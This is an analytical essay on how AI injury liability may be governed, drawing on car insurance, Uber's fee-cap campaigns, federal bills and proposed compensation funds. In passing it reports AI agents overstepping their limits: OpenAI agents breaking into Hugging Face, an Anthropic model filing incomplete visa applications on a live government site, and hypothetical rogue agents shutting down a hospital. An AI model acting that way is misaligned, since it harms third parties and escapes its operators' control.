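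If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian who loses £80,000 as a result, the car's insurer pays her and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer under existing law. She keeps the £80,000 whether or not the insurer recovers it. The manufacturer may avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the flaw when it sold the car. In that case the insurer bears the loss and will probably raise premiums.

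The rule had few obvious losers. Manufacturers' liability stayed the same, victims kept their other claims, and insurers kept a product that motorists had to buy. Insurers had feared that driverless cars would slash their premiums and profits, according to Road Safety GB's *Government outlines insurance plans for autonomous vehicles*.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this rule, as HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) confirms. But insurers still don't know how much crash data they will get. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* reports that the government accepts in principle that companies should have to share it, and is considering making them keep it for 39 months. Without that data, an insurer may be unable to show that the manufacturer was responsible, in which case motorists would pay for defects in the technology.

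An American state could copy the rule, but badly injured people would get less from it unless the state also required much more insurance. British law requires unlimited cover for injuries, while many American motorists carry $50,000 or less.

### Congress tries again

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set national rules for self-driving cars and limited what states could do. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, the next month. Several Democratic senators then blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill, mainly over safety. The trial lawyers' association wanted that bill to ban forced arbitration. The full Senate never voted on the AV START Act, and both bills expired in January 2019.

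Arbitration matters more for taxi passengers than for motorists in an ordinary crash, because passengers accept an app's terms before the ride, while a motorist has no contract with the stranger who hits her. In 2016, passengers in Uber's self-driving test cars in Pittsburgh reportedly had to give up the right to sue even for negligence. A bill that preserved every state's tort law would not help a passenger whose contract kept her out of court.

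The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would also override state self-driving laws and allow cars without steering wheels. An industry group supported it and unions resisted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The Center for Auto Safety (2026) told Congress that an early draft would let manufacturers hide details of crashes, which a victim's lawyer would need.

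In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no but still predicted a bipartisan law, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

Driverless trucks did better in Congress. Representative Vince Fong proposed national rules for them in the AMERICA DRIVES Act in 2025, and his proposal later became part of a $580 billion transport bill. A House committee approved that bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Most members who voted for it surely did so because of roads and bridges. As with vaccine compensation, the larger bill gave legislators other reasons to support a disputed measure.

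Federal safety rules could affect lawsuits even if Congress left tort law alone. In 2000 the Supreme Court barred an injury suit against Honda because the suit conflicted with the purpose of a federal safety standard, but in 2011 the Court allowed one against Mazda. The Trump administration is now developing rules for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A manufacturer that followed those rules might argue that a jury cannot demand something different.

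### Uber goes after the lawyers' fees

Uber has campaigned against lawyers' fees instead of asking voters for no-fault. In 2024 it began collecting signatures in Nevada for a measure to cap contingency fees at 20% in civil cases. It spent $5 million, and more than 200,000 people signed. In January 2025 the state's supreme court unanimously blocked the measure because its description was misleading. Uber then made a deal in the legislature to carry less than the $1.5 million of insurance previously required, according to *Uber's Ballot Initiative*, an account by the law firm DK Law.

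In October 2025 Uber filed a constitutional amendment in California that would have guaranteed car crash victims 75% of any settlement. It would also have tied what they could recover for medical care to the lower rates public health programmes pay. Fee limits had been much more popular than no-fault when Californians voted on both in 1988. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who opposed the measure, told CalMatters that voters might approve it because of its "bumper sticker quality" (*Uber ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors*, 2026).

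An article reposted by Consumer Watchdog describes a family that settled for $3.4 million, of which the lawyer received $1.2 million. Capping the lawyer's fee at 25% would have cut it to $850,000 and raised the family's share from $2.2 million to $2.55 million. But if the limits on medical damages had reduced the settlement by more than about $467,000, the family would have received less than $2.2 million, though it might also have owed its doctors less.

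People with smaller claims might not have found a lawyer. On a $150,000 settlement, the cap would reduce a one-third fee from $50,000 to $37,500. That could discourage a lawyer from taking a driverless crash case, which may need software experts as well as doctors. Tratten (2026) complained in *CAOC is fighting back against the Uber initiative* that Uber could still pay its own lawyers whatever it liked.

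Uber had put an estimated $12 million into its ballot measure to cap lawyers' fees in traffic crash cases by January 2026, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber’s Controversial Ballot Measure Seeks Caps on Lawyers Fees in Traffic Crashes* (2026). Lawyers' groups responded with three rival initiatives, and the Consumer Attorneys of California led the funding with $30 million, according to Ground News' *Uber’s California ballot initiative sparks showdown with lawyers, doctors*. The lawyers' measure that qualified for the ballot would have made ride-hailing companies more liable for sexual misconduct against passengers and drivers. It threatened Uber with new lawsuits and months of bad publicity, though it had nothing to do with fees.

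Each side spent tens of millions of dollars, the Daily Journal reported. On June 18, 2026, one day after both measures qualified, the two sides agreed to withdraw them. Uber promised stronger safety measures, and the lawyers accepted limits on claims for treatment by doctors who take a share of a later settlement as payment. According to the Miami Herald, the limits apply to people hurt in Uber or Lyft accidents.

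Uber failed to cap fees in either state but got something narrower each time. California's doctors and lawyers had reached a similar compromise over malpractice in 2022. Uber's California deal did not change the lawyers' percentage in car crash cases, including driverless ones, and did not settle whether a victim must prove that the software was defective.

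## Which AI liability regime is most likely to be adopted?

Uber and California's lawyers made a deal because each had a ballot measure that the other feared. No group in the AI liability fight has that kind of leverage yet, so the most likely outcome is one that doesn't require a deal. There is about an 80% chance that by the end of 2030, judges will still be applying ordinary state tort law to most AI injuries, and legislatures will have added narrow statutes about particular products.

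### How AI differs from cars and medicine

Most adults drive, so most people who would have paid for no-fault car insurance could also have claimed from it. With AI, a few developers would pay, while millions of users and bystanders could be harmed. Suppose a no-fault scheme saved developers $500 million a year and they passed all of it on to 100 million subscribers. Each subscriber would save $5. The motorists in the earlier example stood to gain four times as much, and even they had no reason to fight for it. A hospital that a rogue agent had shut down might not be a subscriber, in which case it would save nothing.

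Only a few companies develop advanced AI, so voters don't have to imagine themselves as the defendant. This makes no-fault less likely and developer liability more likely. The Future of Life Institute (2026) uses this point in a second model bill, which proposes strict liability. The bill likens advanced AI to other abnormally dangerous activities, partly because few companies develop and profit from it. But because they are few, these companies can also organise easily against such a bill, as Olson would expect.

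The lack of claims data on AI errors favours ordinary tort law. A judge can decide one case without knowing how many others there are, but a legislature needs an estimate of total losses to set a levy for a compensation fund. When reformers proposed no-fault car insurance, insurers had decades of crash records, and RAND could use claims to estimate the savings. If AI errors cause between 10,000 and a million compensable losses a year, averaging $5,000 each, a fund would cost between $50 million and $5 billion a year, and no legislature could set a levy from so wide a range.

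Better records of AI incidents may come slowly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* explains that existing rules don't reliably make companies report serious incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes federal efforts to collect more reports. In one of its examples, an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website during a test. The government processed none of them, so an insurer could learn little about what AI errors cost, even from many such cases.

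Because AI could cause a catastrophe, legislators are more likely to adopt a separate rule for the largest harms than they were for cars or medicine. That rule may focus on prevention rather than compensation. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate for the most advanced models and in some respects perverse, and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' safety work beforehand. Legislators who accept this argument have a reason to assign the checks to an agency and leave the rules for lawsuits unchanged.

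AI developers are much richer than doctors, but doctors have political advantages that are hard to buy. Doctors live in every legislator's district, and patients notice when obstetricians stop delivering babies. Californians sided with doctors by about two to one in 2014, when they rejected an attempt by lawyers to raise the cap on malpractice damages. Most voters now want new government rules for AI, according to an October Reuters poll reported by Claims Journal. Developers will therefore find it harder to win a liability cap or a broad safe harbour in a public fight. They are more likely to win exemptions and narrow definitions, because few voters read them.

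Plaintiffs' lawyers earn little from AI cases so far. Small stakes kept them neutral in the vaccine debate, and might have done so here if they didn't expect AI litigation to grow. If 1,000 cases a year eventually settled for an average of $1 million, lawyers charging one-third would earn $333 million a year. They will need that income more if driverless cars take away much of their crash work. They already oppose preemption and safe harbours, and their opposition to any scheme that bars lawsuits will probably grow stronger with each year of litigation. A no-fault bargain would therefore be politically easiest now, but nobody yet has the data to design one.

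### A ranking to the end of 2030

| Outcome | Who would have to support it | Hardest obstacles | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state tort law decides most AI injury claims, alongside scattered statutes | A sponsor and a majority for each narrow statute | State committees and governors | 80% |
| Federal product liability for AI in general | Democrats, parents, trial lawyers and several Republicans | 60 Senate votes and the president | 15% |
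| A no-fault fund for one kind of AI harm | Companies that would pay and an organised group of victims | Agreeing on who qualifies and who pays | 10% |
| Federal preemption with a safe harbour against injury claims | Developers, investors, business groups and some Democrats | Democratic committee chairs and 60 Senate votes | 7% |
| A cap on liability for catastrophes | Developers, insurers and a government willing to cover losses | Congress, the Treasury and safety groups | 5% |
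| General no-fault for AI | Nearly every group at once | Lawyers, cost and every veto point in Congress | Under 1% |

The chances add up to more than 100% because a fund or a cap could exist alongside ordinary tort law. They are judgements, and the estimates for the fund, the safe harbour and the cap are close enough that a well-informed person could rank them differently.

Ordinary tort law has an advantage because it stays in force whenever legislators deadlock, though they may still pass tougher statutes. New Jersey's bill A5607 would make a chatbot's provider liable for injuries to users even if it had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on October 19. It is based on a model bill from three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer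 Federation of America and Fairplay. Conservative legislators and companies have long drafted model bills for states, and consumer groups can cheaply do the same. If seven states took up the model and each had an independent one in ten chance of passing it, the chance that at least one would pass it is 52%.

Such statutes will leave large gaps. A5607's duty protects chatbot users, so it wouldn't help a hospital attacked by a rogue AI agent. The website Humanoid Liability explains that under California's AB 316, a company can't blame its AI for acting autonomously, but it can still argue that it took ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the victim was partly at fault.

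Rogue agents expose another gap, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable". The Hawley–Murphy bill would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold them liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A federal law limited to agents has perhaps a 25% chance of passing, and it would add to a scattered set of statutes because it would cover only one kind of harm.

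**Federal product liability** would help many more people. The broadest Senate proposal would cover financial and reputational harm as well as injuries, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Victims would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The plumbing-supply firm could then bring a product claim for its lost $60,000. But the bill's breadth also gives every business that sells AI a reason to oppose it.

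A general AI liability law has perhaps a 5% chance of passing before 2029. President Trump might find a liability bill easier to sign than mandatory safety rules, since his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", but Bessent was arguing for existing law. From 2029, Democrats might have a 40% chance of holding the presidency and both chambers, and a 20% chance of passing a general law if they do. If the chance under any other government is 3%, the total is about 14%.

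**A narrow no-fault fund** would face the least resistance where lawyers have little income to lose. Mistaken payments by AI agents are a good candidate because most are too small to interest a lawyer and the agent's log records what happened. Credit cards are a partial precedent. Since the 1970s, federal law has limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, even if the card company was careful. Firms that sell payment agents might accept a similar rule if customers wouldn't trust an agent without it. But they might instead offer a guarantee in their contracts, and then nobody would need to lobby for a fund. The causes of injury are clearer with driverless taxis, but lawyers would have far more income to lose.

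**Preemption with a safe harbour** has wealthy supporters but unusually many opponents. Unions and consumer advocates came out against the Great American AI Act within two days of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That bill would probably have left most tort claims intact, and one that also blocked them would give trial lawyers a stronger reason to join the opposition. Preemption without the safe harbour is more likely, at perhaps 25%, because Democrats could accept it in exchange for federal safety rules or a right to sue.

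The administration has also made a safe harbour awkward for Republicans. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Pringle (2026) reports that Bessent accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield", which he called "bad business for the American people". A weaker form of protection may not need Congress. In November, a White House task force advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. Such a limit could spare a company a fine, but it couldn't stop an injured person from suing.

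**A catastrophe cap** would follow the model of the Price-Anderson Act. Nuclear suppliers got their cap by threatening not to build reactors without one, but AI developers are already building and selling their models, so a similar threat from them would be hard to believe. A cap would also leave taxpayers or victims to bear the largest losses, an arrangement Bessent rejected.

Administrators of a **general no-fault** fund for AI would have to handle claims as different as a bad tax calculation, a false accusation and a death, and decide in each case whether AI was the cause. This is a worse version of the problem that kept no-fault out of medicine. No large group has asked for such a fund.

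### What could upset the ranking

A disaster would do the most to change which regime is likely to be adopted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress took 11 days to limit the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and create a fund that paid victims without proof of fault. About 97% of the families of people who died chose the fund over a lawsuit. Congress can therefore quickly pass a liability cap and a compensation fund together if it wants to rescue an industry.

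Legislators saw the airlines largely as victims of the September 11 attackers. A developer whose model had caused deaths would get less sympathy, though it would have a better argument for protection if a terrorist had used the model. If an AI system clearly caused hundreds of American deaths, the chance of general federal liability within two years might rise to a third, and a fund for that disaster's victims would be at least as likely. Either response would also require people to know what had happened, and GovAI points out that neither California's nor Europe's reporting rules secured an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

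An insurance withdrawal would matter more in the states. In 1986, when liability cover was scarce, 41 state legislatures limited injury lawsuits. AI exclusions have not caused anything similar so far, partly because a bookkeeping company that can't insure its AI agent can switch it off or carry on uninsured, whereas an obstetrician who can't get cover has to stop delivering babies. The pressure on state legislators would grow if banks or large customers refused to deal with uninsured businesses. Legislators would then probably cap damages or move liability from deployers to developers. Federal product liability might also become more attractive to deployers, who mostly stay out of that debate at present.

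A very large verdict would probably strengthen ordinary tort law at first, because it would attract more lawyers and more cases. Developers would be keener on a federal bargain, but the lawyers would demand more in return. Vaccine verdicts led to a compensation programme because manufacturers threatened to stop supplying a product that states required, but OpenAI is unlikely to withdraw ChatGPT over one jury award. A ruling for the defence could do more to prompt legislation. If California's highest court held that a chatbot was a service rather than a product, parents who had relied on the courts would have to turn to the legislature.

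A new president in January 2029 could remove the most obvious obstacle to federal liability, but a bill would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate. A Republican president with a Republican Congress would raise the chance of preemption with a safe harbour to perhaps 15%, but that president might oppose shielding the companies, as Bessent does.

### How early choices could lock in

Some of the most durable choices about liability may be made through industry standards. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let leading AI companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards. American judges treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. If the body decided that an agent needs human approval only for payments above $100,000, the bookkeeping company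 could point out that the $60,000 transfer met the standard. Insurers might write the same figure into their policies, and software firms would build it into their products. A later legislature that preferred $10,000 would have to persuade all of them to change.

Court decisions could have a similar effect. The first plaintiffs are mostly families of people who died or were badly hurt, so judges are deciding what counts as a defective chatbot in cases about suicide and violence, and law firms are learning to prove these cases. Financial losses may stay outside the rules because few people sued over them early on, and later cases may change little, like later draws from Pierson's urn.

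Temporary preemption could also last. After a three-year freeze on state laws, no state would have three years of evidence about a different rule, and companies would have built their compliance departments around the federal rule. They would then ask Congress to extend the freeze, with more employees and money than they have today. Callander describes this race between companies' influence and legislators' learning, but here the freeze itself would slow the learning. An expiry date doesn't determine whether a law will last, since Colorado let its no-fault law lapse and Florida revived its own within days.

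### The case that interest groups matter less

Public opinion has already prevailed over industry lobbying on some AI questions. AI companies could not stop California from letting chatbot users sue, and 99 senators voted to remove a moratorium that much of the industry wanted. Technology shares fell sharply after the November election, partly over fears that the new Congress would slow AI development, so investors may expect more such defeats. If voters' views decide the matter, 35% or 40% is a more sensible estimate of the chance of federal product liability than 15%.

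Judges may influence which regime is adopted more than voters or lobbyists do. Judge Anne Conway's ruling in *Garcia* did more to establish AI product liability than any bill in Congress, and trade associations could not block it. Danzon found that earlier court decisions predicted malpractice reform in the 1970s better than the strength of medical lobbies did. Interest groups do pay for briefs and, in many states, judicial elections, but the outcome of a case depends heavily on which family sues, in which court, and what the company's documents show.

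Ideology is the other rival explanation. Party control predicted malpractice reform better than the size of the health or legal sector did. On AI, however, the parties have not taken their usual positions. Republicans such as Hawley and Bessent want AI companies to stay liable, which a simple count of campaign donations would not predict.

These are good reasons to doubt that lobbying decides when a law passes or how voters feel about it. They explain less about what the law contains. Public anger helped produce California's chatbot statute, but the statute doesn't cover several kinds of chatbot. The forecast that ordinary tort law will survive can't settle the argument, because American lawmaking has so many veto points that almost any theory predicts the same outcome. Better tests would be whether Congress passes a popular liability bill that both developers and deployers oppose, and whether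 any new law covers people like the owners of the supply firm, who have lost money and have nobody to lobby for them.

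## How should an AI liability law be designed if it is to pass and last?

Ordinary tort law will probably keep deciding most AI injury claims, but legislatures will supplement it with statutes, and a few may create funds, safe harbours or insurance requirements. Small details caused much of the damage to earlier schemes, and drafters could have settled most of these details before anyone's income depended on them.

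### Figures and thresholds

Every dollar amount in the law should rise automatically with prices. Inflation cut the value of California's fixed malpractice cap by four-fifths, which helped doctors, and wore down the fixed thresholds in no-fault laws, which helped lawyers. Indexing both a cap and a threshold in one bill denies each side a gain from inflation, so each has something to trade. Victims lose nothing, though insurers' costs become slightly harder to predict. A fixed yearly increase is a weaker substitute. California's new cap will eventually grow by 2% a year, and if prices rose by 4% a year, it would lose about a third of its real value in 20 years.

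Technical thresholds go out of date too. In 2025 Rhode Island legislators proposed strict liability for developers of models above a $100 million cost threshold. Gilrein (2025), testifying for the trade group TechNet, called the figure arbitrary and likely to be outdated soon. The 2026 bill had no threshold, and Gilrein (2026) objected that it defined developers too broadly. Opponents will attack either version, so drafters may as well choose the one that works better.

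The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 to succeed the Great American AI Act draft, handles this only partly. A Commerce Department official would review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every two years, accounting for inflation, but could only raise them (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026, text published by Rep. Trahan's office). In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) estimated that AI algorithms become around 400% more efficient each year, so a future model could be dangerous while using too little computing power to be covered. Allowing the thresholds only to rise therefore benefits developers but weakens safety.

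A threshold for suing should depend on something harder to inflate than the medical bills used in no-fault laws. For mistaken payments by AI agents, the law could count only the amount that left the bank account, and ignore lost orders and consultants' fees. This would make it harder for lawyers to inflate claims, but a firm whose main loss was an order might be unable to sue.

When reaching a damage threshold would protect companies from liability, they can also try to reach it. Illinois's SB 3444 might have let developers do this by adding separate thefts together. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk requires the damage to come from one incident, and a safe harbour should require the same.

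### Paying repairers and lawyers

A fund should have a price list for the services it buys from the start, unlike the no-fault schemes in Florida and Michigan. An AI fund might pay firms to trace stolen money or repair hacked computers. These firms don't depend on such a fund yet, so they would probably resist a price list less now than later. The companies financing the fund would benefit from the list, but if the prices were too low, victims would struggle to find anyone to do the work, as some Michigan crash patients did.

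The fund could pay lawyers' fees even when a claim fails, as the vaccine programme does, but without Florida's fee multiplier. A fixed fee for each claim and an hourly rate for appeals would give victims legal help without rewarding lawyers for prolonging disputes. Lawyers would still earn less than they do from a successful lawsuit. A limit on private contingency fees would save some victims money but would also start the kind of fight Uber had in California.

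The law should also let claimants reject the fund's award and sue. Few vaccine claimants did so, whereas Californians voted down a proposal to ban nearly all crash lawsuits. Companies lose some certainty, but victims are protected if a later administration runs the fund badly. Claimants should have to apply to the fund first, then choose between its award and a lawsuit. If they could take the money and still sue, companies would pay for both systems and have no reason to support the fund.

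### Who runs the fund, and who checks it

People harmed by AI might distrust a fund run by the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, just as parents who said vaccines had injured their children distrusted the health department. Victims would more easily trust judges who hear only AI injury claims, but decisions would be slower. A separate actuary should set the levy, to avoid both a shortfall like the one in Virginia's birth-injury fund and a surplus like the one in Florida's.

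How the fund raises money affects safety. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that national compensation funds encourage carelessness more than any other form of insurance. He gives the example of the oil spill fund, which depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so a company that spills nothing pays the same rate as one that spills often. An AI levy should therefore rise with the harm each company's systems cause. Careful companies would support that, but the increase after one bad year could ruin a start-up unless the law spread it over several years.

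A review date is safer than an expiry date. Colorado lost its no-fault law when the law reached its expiry date. Connecticut chose a review for a pilot scheme, created in 2026, that lets independent organisations verify AI systems. The bill required an evaluation by the end of 2028 and a report to legislators a month later (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

A review is only useful with good data, so a fund should publish the cause of each loss, the amount it paid and how long payment took, without naming the victim. Insurers could then price cover and legislators could see which terms weren't working, though companies with bad records would object to publication.

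### What should preemption leave to the states?

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect children. These limits on states are narrower than those in the earlier draft.

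Ordinary negligence claims would almost certainly survive. A state strict liability law aimed at developers probably would too, because it concerns compensation rather than audits or reports. A claim that a careful developer would have commissioned an extra audit is a harder case, because the developer could reply that only Congress may require one.

One sentence preserving all state claims for damages would settle whether the law shields developers from those claims. Trial lawyers, attorneys general and victims would gain, and developers would keep the single set of safety rules they want. Developers would lose only the chance to persuade a judge that the law also protects them from lawsuits. A developer that opposes the sentence probably wants that protection as well as uniform rules.

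The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it will expire in early January unless Congress acts. But its preemption clause is a reasonable starting point for the next Congress.

### From a shield to a piece of evidence

Ball, then a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom, proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they choose to meet higher safety standards. A government commission would license several private bodies to write standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would be protected from tort liability when somebody misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body did its job badly, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose protection. This is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most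 lenient body.

The shield is narrower than SB 3444's because it applies only to misuse. If a thief used a certified model to forge the invoice that fools the plumbing-supply firm's payment agent, the firm couldn't sue the developer whose model made the forgery, but it could probably still sue the developer whose model misread it. The shield is also broader in one way, because it would protect a merely careless developer after a single death, so it could bar claims like those over the Florida State University shooting.

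Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made a call, and holding AI developers liable for every misuse of intelligence would be close to holding them liable for human behaviour in general. The analogy is partly persuasive, but unlike a phone company, which can't block the fraudulent part of a call, a developer can train its model to refuse a request. Ball also acknowledges that the law heavily regulates many of the industries it protects in this way.

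Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, doubts that the private bodies would stay strict. Developers would choose and pay them, much as banks chose the credit-rating agencies that approved bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball would revoke the licences of lax bodies, but Weil points out that a government able to second-guess these bodies would have less need of them.

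The FRONTIER Act makes this problem worse. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, then protect those verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Victims could recover damages only for deaths and serious injuries, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost millions of dollars through a verifier's carelessness could recover nothing from the verifier. The bill requires yearly reports on whether verifiers are independent, but these are a weak substitute for making verifiers financially liable.

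Whether a liability shield can pass depends heavily on how strong it is. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have protected certified developers from tort claims, and Weil reports that it failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports that Connecticut's governor signed a weaker version as part of a 39-section law. In the version that legislative staff analysed in April, a company could show a jury its certificate in an injury or property damage case, but only if the certificate covered that risk. A company that had been reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a required fix could not do so. The certificate had no effect in cases brought by the attorney general.

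The law also covered chatbots, social media and job applicants, so its passage is weak evidence of how popular certificates are by themselves. Still, it is easier to concede that a certificate can be used as evidence than that it should give immunity. Careful developers get some benefit, lawyers keep their cases, and a jury can ignore a certificate that it finds worthless. Ball suggests a middle option, in which the court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. That would cost victims more, because they would have to explain what the auditors had missed, and it would probably lose the trial lawyers' support.

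### Insurance and strict liability

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers check them. An insurer loses its own money if it approves a dangerous developer, while an auditor usually doesn't. The first customers of Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety-testing company, were fire insurers who would have to pay if they misjudged electrical equipment.

Weil and Arnold (2025), responding to a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI, warn that insurance won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the companies are liable for it. Trout adds that under a negligence rule, courts judge carelessness partly by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covers every developer might save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer would save money only by preventing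 harm or by paying less for it.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) offers a moderate form of strict liability. A developer would be liable even if it had been careful, but only if its AI did something that would count as negligence or an intentional tort or crime if a person did it. The developer would not be liable if the user or a business that had modified the system was at fault.

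For the supply firm, the main question would be whether a careful human bookkeeper would have paid the forged invoice. Other bookkeepers could answer that, so the firm might not need a machine-learning expert. If the bookkeeping company had carelessly switched off an approval step, the firm would have to sue that company instead. The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether "injuries" include purely financial losses, and a drafter should resolve that doubt.

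TechNet was mostly wrong to tell legislators that strict liability would remove the incentive to invest in safety. A developer that pays for every accident saves money by preventing one, and this bill also protects a developer whose AI performs as well as a careful person. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) had a better objection, that the original developer often can't see or control how others use its model. Geistfeld (2026) raises another in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, that strict liability can make it much more expensive for people to insure against injury. If the added expense exceeds the value of the extra safety, strict liability hurts the people it was supposed to help.

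Weil and Trout disagree about what kind of insurance market would work. Weil expects competition to produce accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. Trout expects competing insurers to charge too little at first so they can win customers and collect data. He would require only a few frontier developers to buy cover. Their policies would cover named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more, and could not come from insurance companies the developers own. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, less than a sixth of that amount.

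Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, or up to $30 million a year for $300 million. He expects them to refuse cover much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form an insurer that they own together, and threaten to make existing insurers form a pool if the developers don't. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not finance the research. His proposal is more convincing than Weil's for catastrophes, because insurers can't use small claims to learn much about a disaster that has never happened. Weil's competitive market could work for ordinary losses like the supply firm's, since insurers would receive claims every year.

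Weil underestimates the opposition in thinking that Congress could add compulsory insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act. Insurers would welcome new customers but not an obligation to cover risks they had refused, and start-ups would fear that the requirement would later extend to them. Trade groups have also consistently opposed strict liability. TechNet asked Rhode Island for a negligence rule, and NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) argued that existing fraud and negligence laws were enough. A federal insurance requirement has perhaps a 10% chance of passing by the end of 2030 if it leaves existing liability law alone, and more like 3% if it includes strict liability.

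### Sharing the cost of a catastrophe

Weil suggests making every frontier developer contribute after a catastrophe, as reactor owners must. If five developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion and the one responsible went bankrupt, the other four could still provide $40 billion. They would also have a strong reason to watch each other. Nuclear operators have an inspection body that once got a utility's top executives fired by sharing warnings that had been ignored with the board and the regulator. AI developers would need a similar intermediary because, as Ball notes, sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law.

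*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows the nuclear model more closely. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, nobody else could be sued, and the law would cap what developers owed. Trout argues that a cap far above a company's assets loses little deterrence, because the company couldn't pay more anyway. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. For comparison, Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 80 times that limit. For losses that private insurers can't cover, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that charges each developer according to its risk.

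Deployers would support this arrangement because it removes them from the lawsuit. Trial lawyers would get an easier case but lose the second defendant they have asked Congress to preserve. Developers would be the hardest group to persuade. Dozens of nuclear reactors can share a bill, but there are only a few frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already fought over a safe harbour. A careful company may also not want to insure a rival it considers reckless. The plan is a sound way to pay victims, but it will probably have to wait until a disaster or insurers' refusal to provide cover makes developers want it.

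### A fund for mistaken payments

A smaller scheme, with invented figures, shows more clearly how each term changes the politics. Each year, AI payment agents send $100 million to thieves. Of the 5,000 victims, 1,000 lose $60,000 each. They sue and settle for the full amount, and their lawyers take a third of it. The other 4,000 lose $10,000 each and get nothing, because no lawyer will take a case that small. Companies pay $60 million in settlements and $40 million to defend themselves. Deployers pay $80 million of these costs and developers pay $20 million.

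A fund would replace these lawsuits and pay every victim 70% of the stolen money. It would cost $70 million in awards and $10 million to run, and deployers would pay 80% of the levy. Victims would receive 88% of the money spent, up from 40% now and close to the 85% Ball cites for the vaccine programme. The table shows each group's yearly gain or loss compared with today. Each row after the first changes one term of the original fund.

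| Version of the fund | Victims | Deployers | Developers | Plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +$30m | +$16m | +$4m | −$20m |
| Developers pay half the levy | +$30m | +$40m | −$20m | −$20m |
| Victims get 100% of their losses | +$60m | −$8m | −$2m | −$20m |
| Fund pays lawyers $2,000 a claim | +$30m | +$8m | +$2m | −$10m |
| Victims may reject the award and sue | +$32m | +$9m | +$2m | −$17m |
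| Maximum award stays at $42,000 while prices double | +$9m | +$33m | +$8m | −$20m |

The original fund puts victims and companies on the same side, against plaintiffs' lawyers. It could still fail, because most future victims don't know they will need it and developers gain too little to campaign for it. If developers had to pay half the levy, they would join the lawyers in opposing the fund. If the fund paid victims in full, both kinds of company would oppose it, although this version would be best for the people who lost money.

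The fifth row assumes that 100 victims with strong cases reject their awards and settle for $90,000 each. Combining the right to reject an award with the $2,000 fee would reduce the lawyers' loss to $7 million. Some lawyers might prefer a quick fee to a long case, so their association might stay neutral. But the companies' saving would shrink to about $1 million, so they would need another reason to support the fund, such as customers who will pay more for an agent with a guaranteed refund. If a million customers each paid $10 more, the companies would gain $10 million.

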